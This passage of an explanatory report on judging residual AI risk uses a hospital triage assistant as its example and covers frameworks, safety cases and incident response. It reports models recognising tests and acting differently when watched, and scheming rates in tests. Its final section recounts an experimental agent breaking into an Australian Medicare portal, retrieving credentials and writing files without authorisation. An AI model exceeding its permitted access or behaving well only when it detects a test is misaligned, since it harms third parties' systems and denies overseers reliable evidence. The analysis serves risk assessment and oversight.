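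The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6.

These figures show how well models recognise tests when asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports results from the UK's AI Security Institute that compare this with how often models mention the possibility of a test unprompted. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who only searches a model's written reasoning for such mentions could conclude that the problem is shrinking when it is growing. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such mentions to be extremely rare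 in its own tests, and rightly treats their frequency as a lower bound on how often models suspect a test.

There is evidence that recognising a test can change what a model does, though it does not necessarily do so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites an experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. Such changes can make a test understate or overstate the risk. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave well because it expects a grade, or badly because it thinks that nothing in a simulation is real.

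The measurements are also rough. A question about tests may make a model suspicious, and nobody has checked whether models answer it honestly. The real transcripts came from public sources and may not resemble a hospital's messages. Li and colleagues found that the choice of transcripts and questions can shift scores by more than the differences between models.

How much test recognition matters depends on the type of failure. A model that doesn't understand that "pressure under my ribs" can mean a heart attack will probably miss it in a test too. Recognition is more worrying for conduct, such as whether an agent opens records it has no reason to open. Suppose an agent behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises a random half of 3,000 tests. Only the other 1,500 provide evidence, so the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, which is tolerable. But if the agent recognises all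 the dramatic cases and none of the dull ones, the tests provide no evidence about the dramatic cases, which matter most.

The second possibility seems more likely. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) suggests that it may be impossible to prevent models from recognising some tests, because many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real life. Such a task is therefore a strong clue that the model is being tested. This is a serious problem for armed forces, which cannot rehearse a war under real conditions. The hospitals are better off, because they can test the assistant on the day's real messages while clerks still do the sorting.

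### Borrowing from nuclear power and aviation

Nuclear engineers estimate the probability of failures too rare to measure directly by combining the probabilities of smaller faults. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. For each safety system, a fault tree works backwards from its failure to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. The engineers have data on individual faults, such as how often a valve sticks, and can use them to calculate how often several faults occur together, if they correctly account for how the faults depend on one another.

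Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for everything else. They want the same for advanced AI, but doubt that anyone can give strong guarantees about opaque models, and call for research into verifiable designs. A hospital can already do something similar on a small scale by enforcing a maximum dose in conventional code and estimating how many wrong doses fall below it.

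They also think that AI developers mostly measure capabilities when they should measure risk. For example, a test of how well a model writes malicious code measures a capability, which is a source of risk, but the risk also depends on who would use it, against whom, and with what result. Published scenarios usually cover one area, such as cyberattacks, and few follow the whole path from hazard to harm or account for how the steps depend on each other. Ziosi and colleagues add that new safety practices for advanced AI often fit poorly with established risk management and may even undermine it.

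Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to fill part of this gap. They object to the common rule that a developer adds certain safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability. Since nobody has measured the risk, nobody knows how much the safeguards reduce it. They built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, in which the expected damage per year is roughly

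attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

As a made-up example, if 100 attackers each tried ten times a year, succeeded 2% of the time and did $50,000 of damage with each success, the total damage would be $1 million a year. Murray and colleagues first estimate the damage without AI, then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model that can solve certain test problems. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes the method in full, combines these estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each factor from the range an expert considers plausible, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times to get a range of results.

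The range can become very wide. Suppose each factor in the example could be three times higher or lower. If the errors are independent, the range for the product extends about nine times in either direction, from roughly $110,000 to $9 million.

Nine human experts made the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. To cover more scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and a human specialist checked its figures for implausible values. The results suggest that the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates were significantly higher still for AI that can reliably solve all the test problems.

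On the ransomware scenario, the human and simulated experts agreed fairly well about probabilities, differing by under 6% on average. They agreed much less about quantities such as the number of attackers, where the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower. The human estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. One human expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline they were supposed to start from. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and the gap between the human and simulated estimates of total risk is reason enough to follow their advice.

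### The objection of false precision

A sceptic may ask why anyone would publish an estimate they don't want others to act on. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that some practitioners they respected opposed putting probabilities on design faults at all, considering it a waste of resources and "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion". This criticism has some merit. Touzet and colleagues, who favour numerical estimates, also warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise. A manager who reads "0.5%" in a report may never learn that the figure depends on an assumption of independence that nobody checked.

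Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it. Anyone who recommends better engineering practices instead, as the critics did, still has to argue that these practices lead to fewer accidents, which is a claim about frequencies. If the calculation shows little ground for confidence before a system goes into use, Littlewood and Strigini count this as a benefit of the method. Murray and colleagues argue, more practically, that experts who publish numbers can find out exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "moderate" may not notice that one expects ten times as much damage as the other.

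The reply seems right for comparing options and finding weak assumptions. It is less convincing when someone uses a single number to show that a system is just below a permitted limit. The hospitals should therefore report the whole range, from one urgent message delayed in a year to ten. They should also say that the range is calculated from an upper bound of 200 wrong labels, and that the main unknown is how far the two safeguards overlap. They would then know to spend their next 50 hours of checking on messages the program missed rather than on another 3,000 chosen at random.

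## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

The hospitals now expect between one and ten urgent messages a year to wait two days because the assistant labelled them routine. To decide whether to use the assistant, they also need a rule for judging that risk, and there are at least four. Nuclear regulators often set a fixed limit. Under British safety law, the test is whether a further safeguard would be worth its cost. Medical regulators mostly weigh the risk against the benefit, and a manager who replaces an old system may ask only whether the new one is worse.

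### Fixed limits and "reasonably practicable"

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), combines the first two rules and divides risks into three regions. A risk in the top region is unacceptable whatever the benefits, and the activity has to change or stop unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. A risk in the bottom region is "broadly acceptable" because it is about as small as the risks people ignore in daily life. People tolerate a risk in the middle region for some benefit, provided that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

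Each boundary is a person's chance of dying in a year. The top region begins at 1 in 1,000 for workers and at 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". The bottom region begins at about 1 in 1,000,000 for both groups.

Few activities come near the upper limits. In 1999/2000, the annual risk of death at work was about 1 in 21,000 in British construction and 1 in 389,000 in services. Whether a risk is acceptable therefore usually depends on ALARP rather than on the limits. Under ALARP, an organisation has to adopt a further safeguard unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, so a safeguard is compulsory even if it costs slightly more than that reduction is worth.

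HSE combined several rules because each one fails when used alone. A fixed limit often leads people to plan for unrealistic worst cases. Cost-benefit analysis sets no upper limit on the risk to any one person. Requiring the best available technology would force furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicine factory.

The public also cares about more than the size of a risk. In the late 1990s, the risk of dying from a gas accident in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, below the usual boundary for a broadly acceptable risk. People were still angry about these deaths, particularly when a landlord had skipped a simple safety check to save money. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure centres, although the historical risk was low.

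HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which concerns major industrial hazards, traces the three regions to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. Many industries now use them, though *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, appears to argue that industries often use them badly. A hospital can apply the limits to an AI system, but HSE did not write them for people who are already ill.

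### The same assistant under four rules

Suppose 50,000 patients write to the hospitals each year. As before, one delay in ten does serious harm, and one in five seriously harmed patients dies. Ten delays a year would then cause one death every five years on average, and one delay a year would cause one every fifty years.

Five hundred of these patients have severe heart failure. They write often and mention dangerous symptoms casually because they are used to having them, so half of the delays affect these patients.

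Before the assistant was introduced, clerks sorted the messages by hand. They left 12 urgent messages a year waiting for two days, two of them from heart patients. They also took hours to reach some of the urgent messages they did recognise. The assistant flags most of these within a minute, which saves one life every two years.

One way to decide is to apply a fixed limit, such as HSE's limit of a 1 in 10,000 risk of death for the public. With ten delays a year, the average patient's risk is 0.2 ÷ 50,000, or 1 in 250,000, which is well below the limit. But the heart patients' risk is 0.1 ÷ 500, or 1 in 5,000, which is twice the limit. With only one delay a year, their risk would be 1 in 50,000 and the assistant would pass. The hospitals don't know which number of delays is right, so a cautious risk owner would reject the assistant as it stands.

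The hospitals could send every message from the 500 heart patients straight to a nurse. If each patient writes 20 times a year and each message takes a minute, this would take 167 hours a year and cost £5,000 at £30 an hour. It would prevent between 0.01 and 0.1 deaths a year, which is worth £20,000 to £200,000 if the hospitals value preventing a death at £2 million. Even the lower value exceeds the cost, so the assistant is unacceptable under ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) without this safeguard.

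The assistant's speed saves 0.5 lives a year, and its wrong labels cause at most 0.2 deaths a year. If the hospitals decide by weighing benefit against risk, they should accept it today, because delay would lead to more deaths on average.

**Comparison with the clerks.** The assistant delays at most ten urgent messages a year where the clerks delayed 12, so it passes again. Risk managers call a version of this rule "globally at least equivalent", which Ziosi and colleagues explain allows a new risk if other risks fall by at least as much. The heart patients may not find that convincing, because up to five of their messages would now wait each year instead of two, raising their risk of death from 1 in 12,500 to as much as 1 in 5,000.

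| Rule | Verdict on the assistant as installed | What decides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed limit | Reject, on the cautious estimate | The heart patients' risk of 1 in 5,000 |
| ALARP | Not yet | A cheap safeguard is missing |
| Benefit against risk | Accept | 0.5 lives saved a year, at most 0.2 lost |
| Comparison with the clerks | Accept | At most 10 delays a year instead of 12 |

The rules give different results because two of them add up harm across all patients, while the fixed limit protects each patient separately. Only ALARP requires the hospitals to look for a better version of the assistant. The comparison with the clerks' office is also easy to manipulate. If the office was badly understaffed last year, almost any software will look safe beside it.

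Once the heart patients' messages go to a nurse, the other patients' risk is at most about 1 in 500,000, which is acceptable under three of the rules. Under ALARP, the one safeguard left to consider is having a nurse read the remaining 186,000 or so routine messages on the day they arrive. This would take 3,100 hours and cost £93,000 a year, to prevent deaths valued at between £20,000 and £200,000. At the upper end, the hospitals clearly have to pay. At the lower end, the cost is nearly five times the benefit, and someone has to decide whether that is "grossly" disproportionate. The hospitals would be sensible to spend £1,500 first on 50 hours of checking to narrow the range. HSE warns against using the need for more information as an excuse to postpone a decision, but 50 hours of checking would hardly delay it.

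### What Article 9 and NIST leave to the provider

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the residual risk of a high-risk system to be acceptable, but it does not specify any of the four rules or set a numerical limit. Providers must test their systems against metrics and probability thresholds that they choose themselves in advance. A provider could lawfully use the comparison with the clerks, and a regulator who preferred a fixed limit would have to argue that the provider's judgement was unreasonable.

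*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) reports that EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone these duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Dhiman also notes scholars' objection that whether a system counts as high-risk depends mostly on whether its purpose is on the list. Nobody has to measure how probable or severe the harm is, so a dangerous use that the legislators did not think of may not be covered by Article 9.

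Organisations that follow the voluntary NIST framework document the risks that remain for a system's buyers and end users. A hospital can ask a vendor for this document before signing a contract. But NIST deliberately sets no level of risk tolerance, because it considers that a matter for each organisation and context. A vendor could therefore document a very high remaining risk and still have followed that part of the framework.

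Advanced AI relies mainly on companies that regulate themselves. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, and finds that in those industries government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and companies have to show that they meet it. In the United States, for example, the operator of a nuclear reactor must show that the annual probability of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 and that of a large radioactive release is below 1 in a million.

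### What frontier developers say they would accept

By 2025, twelve AI developers had published safety frameworks describing how they will manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

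The developers scored especially poorly on stating how much risk they would tolerate. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others were below 10%. None gave a tolerance that combines severity with probability. For example, OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it does not state what probability of such harm it would accept. The probability matters because, for a harm of 1,000 deaths, a yearly chance of 1 in 100 means ten expected deaths a year, while 1 in a million means one expected death in a thousand years.

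There are reasons not to take the percentages too literally. Stelling and colleagues scored documents rather than conduct, so a careful company with a short framework scores badly. They call their benchmark aspirational, and some of them helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The benchmark comes from a proposal whose lead author is also one of the scorers. But anyone can check that the probabilities are missing by reading the frameworks.

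Most developers use capability thresholds instead of a tolerance for risk. If a model gains a specified dangerous capability, the developer adds specified safeguards or stops. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often leave out a safety margin, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for one. Without a margin, a model that tested just below the threshold in March may be above it in June because someone has found a better way to use it.

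OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies also allowed them to take competitors into account. In the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic wrote that if another developer released a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small and it might lower its requirements. This is the same comparison rule, but the baseline is the least careful competitor instead of the clerks. If every developer reasons this way, each adds only a little to the risk the others have already created, and the total can keep rising without any of them breaking its own policy.

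Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published risk reports, which may give outsiders better information about the remaining risk but do not oblige Anthropic to keep that risk below any particular level.

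OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal safety group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The leadership is therefore an identifiable risk owner, though it also has to answer for the company's growth. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remained its foundation for managing the most serious risks. By August it was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

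OpenAI suspended the use or training of its models several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its tests had missed. It restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring. In August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment". Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* links these steps to the Hugging Face breach and to early signs that the coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

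OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that the hold ended on 28 August and classifies Astra as Critical. Within days, the company began a release that limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Later in September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

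Developers therefore do not accept every risk they find. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell what level of risk was too high for GPT-6.1 Astra or what level was low enough for Astra, so outsiders cannot predict the next decision or check whether the standard has slipped. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Because a promise to act "as appropriate" is very hard to break, such fines may encourage developers to write vague frameworks.

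### How a safety case treats what is left

A safety case is supposed to let others inspect this kind of judgement. It starts with a claim, such as that a model will not lead to a catastrophe, divides it into smaller claims about each hazard, and gives evidence for each. Feakins and colleagues describe this work as continuing until the developer retires the system. For each risk that remains, the developer records the steps it took to reduce that risk. The risk owner then decides whether to accept the risk or spend more on reducing it.

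Their example is a language model that might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It goes through the following steps:

1. The developer finds that the model has this knowledge because its training data covers the relevant science. The developer judges that it cannot remove all of it, because there is too much data.
2. It trains the model on people's ratings of its answers, so that it learns to refuse dangerous requests. This works imperfectly.
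3. To reduce what remains, it adds deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.
4. Training on people's ratings has a side effect, because a model that learns to please its raters may also learn to flatter users. The risk owner may choose to accept this extra risk of flattery.

The record is useful because a critic can attack each step. Someone could object to the first step, for example, because developers can now filter a good deal of dangerous science out of the training data. The last step is odd because the owner accepts the risk of flattery, although the case was about weapons. Some probability that the model will help a weapon maker surely remains after the third step. A complete safety case would need an estimate of that probability and a decision to accept it, and the example includes neither.

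Feakins and colleagues also cite a report by OpenAI and Apollo Research that deliberative alignment reduced scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1% in their tests. The developer may accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. Whether it should do so depends on what the model can do when it schemes and how often people use it.

Some critics doubt that safety cases are worth the effort. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues that writing one has bad effects on how people think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. An author who has to conclude that a system is safe will tend to find reasons to say so. Feakins and colleagues agree that this happens when people write safety cases badly. They call the result "paper safety" and cite the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. But they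 argue that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

Ziosi and colleagues point out that engineers designed safety cases for mature technologies, and that a safety case cannot rule out hazards nobody has identified. Better habits would not remove this problem. It matters less for the hospitals' assistant, which can only apply one of two labels, than for a general-purpose agent. A safety case for such an agent may be most useful for showing which claims have no evidence behind them.

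### People who bear a risk that others accepted

The hospital board accepts the risk of using the assistant without asking the heart patients who may die as a result. People who live near a hospital can at least find out that it uses an AI system, but someone whose bank is robbed by a hacker using an AI model may never have heard of the model's developer.

No society could function if every action that puts others at risk needed everyone's consent. People tolerate power stations they didn't vote for because they want electricity. But imposing a risk without consent is justified only if the benefits reach the people at risk and there is some limit to the risk others can impose on them. HSE's limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers. HSE also wants the people affected to be satisfied with how the decision was made, even if they dislike the result.

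The hospitals can do more than that at little cost by telling the heart patients about the assistant, asking them what they would want, and giving them a telephone number that bypasses it. An AI developer cannot consult everyone a cyberattack might harm, but it could ask for outside views on how much risk is tolerable. Stelling and colleagues found that the twelve developers hardly did so. The better solution is probably the one from nuclear power, in which a public authority sets the limit, because voters can dismiss a government that sets it badly but not a company's board.

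OpenAI now calls for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Such rules would bind every developer, which would weaken the excuse developers have for taking risks because a competitor is less careful. The rules would not settle how much risk is acceptable unless legislators also set a limit on the risk itself.

### An excuse that fits any amount of risk

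"Risk can never be zero" is true of both a well-run nuclear power station and the adventure centres before they needed licences, so it cannot justify any particular level of risk. A vendor could say it whether its assistant delayed ten urgent messages a year or a thousand.

People who honestly argue that risk cannot be eliminated should be able to say how large the remaining risk is, which further safeguards they considered, and why they rejected them. The ALARP rule helps because it puts the burden of proof on the organisation. A hospital board that refused to pay a nurse £5,000 a year to read the heart patients' messages could not defend itself by pointing out that nurses make mistakes too. Similarly, the public was angry about gas deaths, even though the risk was tiny, because a cheap check would have prevented some of them.

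ALARP can also become an excuse. "Reasonably practicable" depends on a cost estimate that the organisation usually makes itself, and a vendor can make any safeguard look unaffordable by pricing the most expensive version. An outside reviewer should therefore see the options the vendor rejected as well as the one it chose.

Defenders of deployment can fairly object that critics can always think of one more test, while every two years of delay loses a life the assistant would have saved. Anyone who asks the hospitals to wait should have to estimate the harm from the delay, just as the hospitals have to estimate the harm from the assistant's mistakes.

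### Rare disasters behind a low average

The hospitals' assistant causes at most 0.2 deaths a year. A hypothetical AI system that controls a region's ambulances, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a failure that kills 2,000 people, would also cause 0.2 expected deaths a year. In a region of four million people, the average person's risk from the system would be 1 in 20 million a year, far below HSE's boundary for a broadly acceptable risk.

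There are good reasons to treat the two systems differently even though their expected number of deaths is the same. The hospitals can notice the first few delayed messages and correct the assistant, but the ambulance system's first failure is the disaster. The estimate for the ambulance system is also much less reliable, because no realistic amount of testing can show that it fails only once in 10,000 years. If it actually fails once in 100 years, the expected toll is 20 deaths a year, and the region may not find out for decades.

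A limit on individual risk will not rule out such a system. Nuclear regulators therefore also limit how often a large accident may happen, whatever the average person's risk. HSE holds that some consequences are too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood". Frontier developers have defined the disasters they want to prevent, so they would only need to add a maximum frequency to have such a limit.

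The problem becomes harder if the disaster is human extinction. Feakins and colleagues point out that its severity seems to be infinite, so even a negligible probability produces an infinite risk. They think ALARP eases this difficulty, because a risk owner may deploy a system once further reductions in risk would cost grossly more than they achieve. But if the harm were infinite, no finite cost could be disproportionate to any reduction in its probability, and ALARP would require the developer to keep spending forever. People who accept such a risk are treating the harm as finite or the probability as zero, and they should state which.

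### When to refuse

The argument for refusing to deploy a system is strongest when its risk exceeds a limit and nobody can reduce it enough, when a failure would be irreversible and nobody can estimate its probability, or when something safer does the same job. In the first case, HSE's rule already leads to refusal unless there are exceptional reasons. Some fears about frontier models fit the second case, which is also close to Perrow's reason for wanting to give up nuclear power.

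Developers answer that if they refuse, a less careful competitor will go ahead. Anthropic took this view in its February 2026 policy, and the argument has some force. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model next month anyway, one company's refusal prevents only a month of harm, and the company may lose influence it could have used to make the industry safer. But the argument depends on the rival not stopping too. OpenAI's pauses in the summer suggest that a leading developer can stop for some weeks and survive. Armies have more reason to make the same argument about their enemies, because an enemy's faster system can kill soldiers who wait.

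It hardly applies to hospitals, because a neighbouring hospital buying a dangerous assistant does not make it safer for this one to do the same. A hospital can also refuse an assistant for a limited time or for a limited group of patients. The group in the example could start using the assistant tomorrow for the 49,500 patients without severe heart failure, have a nurse keep handling the others' messages, and review the decision after six months, when it will know whether the true number of delays is closer to one a year or ten.

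## Preparing for the failures that still happen

Suppose the supplier updates the model in the third month of the hospitals' six-month trial. The new version misreads a common way of describing chest pain, and the assistant and both safeguards behind it miss five urgent messages a day. If the hospitals notice after 60 days, 300 messages will have been left waiting, compared with ten if they notice after two days. On the earlier assumption that one delay in ten does serious harm, about 30 patients are badly harmed in the first case and one in the second.

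To get from 300 to ten by prevention alone, with detection still taking 60 days, the supplier would have to cut the failures from five a day to one every six days. That is hard to do for a fault nobody knows about. Roughly,

harm = failures per day × days until someone stops them × harm per failure − harm that someone can still repair.

Developers mostly work on the first factor, while the hospitals can do a lot about the second and the last. For example, they can still phone a patient whose message has waited since yesterday.

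### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, apply similar reasoning to whole societies. Governments and developers can reduce harm by changing what AI systems can do and who gets them, or everyone else can adapt so that the same systems in the same hands do less damage. They want more adaptation because controlling the systems and access to them is getting harder. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Some developers release models without safeguards, and small teams can cheaply remove safeguards from a model if they have its weights.

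Bernardi and colleagues describe three points at which adaptation can help, using the example of a criminal who has AI write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by keeping staff names and addresses off the web (avoidance). It can make the attack less likely to succeed, for example by training staff and letting very few people open the most sensitive files (defence). And it can limit the damage from a theft by keeping some false documents on its servers, so that a buyer of the stolen files can't trust them (remedy). They offer the scheme to help people find measures and don't claim that any particular measure works.

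Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, makes an economic case for resilience. He expects damaging AI incidents to keep happening, partly for Perrow's reasons, and argues that countries should compete on AI's benefits minus the losses from incidents. Suppose one country gains 100 a year from AI and loses 40 to incidents, while another starts a year later, gains the same and loses 20. The second country catches up four years after the first started, and then pulls ahead. These figures are invented, and Jackson's own scenarios are also hypothetical, so the paper shows only that resilience could decide such a race.

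*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that governments hold regular exercises in which officials, companies and non-profit groups work through a simulated AI incident together. It also calls for AI companies to help update the government's cyber response playbooks, and for a standing procedure to learn from incidents. It argues for starting early mainly because effective measures take time to develop, so a government that waits for complete evidence will not have them when it needs them.

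### Seven tasks

The same work in a hospital is more mundane. Most of it costs little, and managers can easily postpone it because a missing piece usually causes no trouble until something else fails.

| Task | For the hospitals' assistant | How its absence shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named people with authority to switch off | A duty manager who may stop it at any hour without asking anyone | Staff find the fault on Saturday and the assistant runs until Monday |
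| Logs | Every message, its label, the model version and each change of settings | Nobody can list the patients whose messages waited |
| Alarms | A daily check of routine messages, and a number of errors that triggers action | A patient or a journalist finds the fault first |
| Rollback | The previous version, ready to restore | The hospitals have to choose between a faulty assistant and none |
| Rehearsed fallback | Clerks who sort messages by hand one morning a month | Managers leave a faulty system on because nobody can do the work without it |
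| Notification | A list of whom to tell, with telephone numbers that work at night | The people affected hear late or through the wrong channel |
| Review afterwards | A written account of the causes, with an owner and a date for each repair | The same failure happens again |

Authority is the easiest of these to have formally but not in practice. RIMPA (2026), an association of records managers, relays a warning to boards that those in charge of cyber security need both the authority and the resources to respond, and that leaders should not assume existing controls will work in a real incident. A duty manager who has never switched the assistant off may hesitate to do so during an incident at night.

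A log also needs an alarm that goes off when the number of records drops. OpenAI had no such alarm in November 2025, when its engineers split one service into several and forgot a setting, so one of the new services stopped recording events such as the creation of access keys and the removal of users. An unrelated fault had disabled the monitoring that might have caught this. OpenAI learned of the gap from customers in February (OpenAI, 2026). Its engineers fixed it in under two and a half hours, but they could not recover who had made the changes. An organisation investigating a break-in during those months might have found that an access key was new but been unable to find out who created it.

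An alarm for the assistant can be simple. The assistant labels about 500 messages a day as routine. If five of them are urgent and a nurse rereads 50 chosen at random, her chance of finding at least one that day is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. On average she finds the first after two and a half days, and her chance of finding one within a week is 97%. In normal times, the assistant misses at most five urgent messages a year among these patients, so her sample would contain one about every two years. A single find is therefore enough reason to investigate. At a minute per message and £30 an hour, the check costs about £9,000 a year.

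Restoring the previous version stops new mistakes, but someone still has to find and relabel the messages that were already labeled wrongly. The supplier may also have withdrawn the old version, so the hospitals' contract should require the supplier to keep it available.

A fallback is necessary even if the assistant never makes a mistake. OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026) records a July 2026 outage that stopped people from using ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The hospitals' clerks would need almost nine hours in total to sort a day's messages by hand, which is manageable if they still know how. NCSC New Zealand's *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI* recommends reviewing plans for business continuity and disaster recovery as well as incident response.

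### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental agent to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The agent ran without the full safeguards of the company's public products. It first tried to get non-public data from a national health statistics institute and failed. It then tried a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme run by the agency Services Australia. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server through the public page, without a password. It read internal files and wrote a file to the server.

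Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the later events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives the date of discovery.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 June | The agent breaks into the portal | Alarms, at both OpenAI and Services Australia |
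| 11 August | OpenAI finds the breach, after 54 days, while reviewing old test and training runs | Nothing new: the logs worked, but nobody had looked at them |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips, 30 days later | Notification |
| 11 September | Services Australia opens the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived | A named person on duty to receive warnings |
| 15 September | Its staff confirm the weakness and tell the national cyber security agency | Speed: validation began only after the weekend |
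| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of the breach | Escalation within the government |

The email came 84 days after the breach, or 83 by local dates, because it was already 19 June in Australia when the breach happened. OpenAI is responsible for most of the delay, but not all of it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that staff checked the inbox once a day.

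The breach did little damage. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read anyone's medical records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calling the impact "relatively minor". The delay mattered more because it left the weakness open. Anyone else could have sent commands to that server for 84 days, and OpenAI knew about the weakness for the last 30 days.

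OpenAI said it spent those 30 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking first has some merit, since a false alarm wastes the recipient's time and a company searching billions of runs will have many doubtful cases. But the month of checking did not produce a complete account. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials, meaning passwords or keys. Its public statement of 28 September, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces at length, lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. If OpenAI could still miss that after a month, it might as well have sent a provisional warning on the first day and corrected it later.

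The government's first account also needed correction. Marles said the agents' contacts with three other Australian websites appeared entirely normal. OpenAI later reported that agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health department reporting system, and that the New South Wales crime statistics bureau's system had returned configuration data and logs. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the Victorian material outsiders were allowed to see.

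OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises and describes the breach as "a new kind of cyber incident". The intruder was new, but the response lacked two familiar safeguards, an alarm and a telephone number. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, more or less conceded this at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". He also said OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

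OpenAI has since added alarms that go off during a test if a model interacts with the internet without authorisation. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that these and other changes allowed the company to warn New South Wales of a further hack within 48 hours. It is unclear whether the 48 hours ran from the hack or from its discovery. Either is a large improvement, though the further hack shows that the agents were still getting out.

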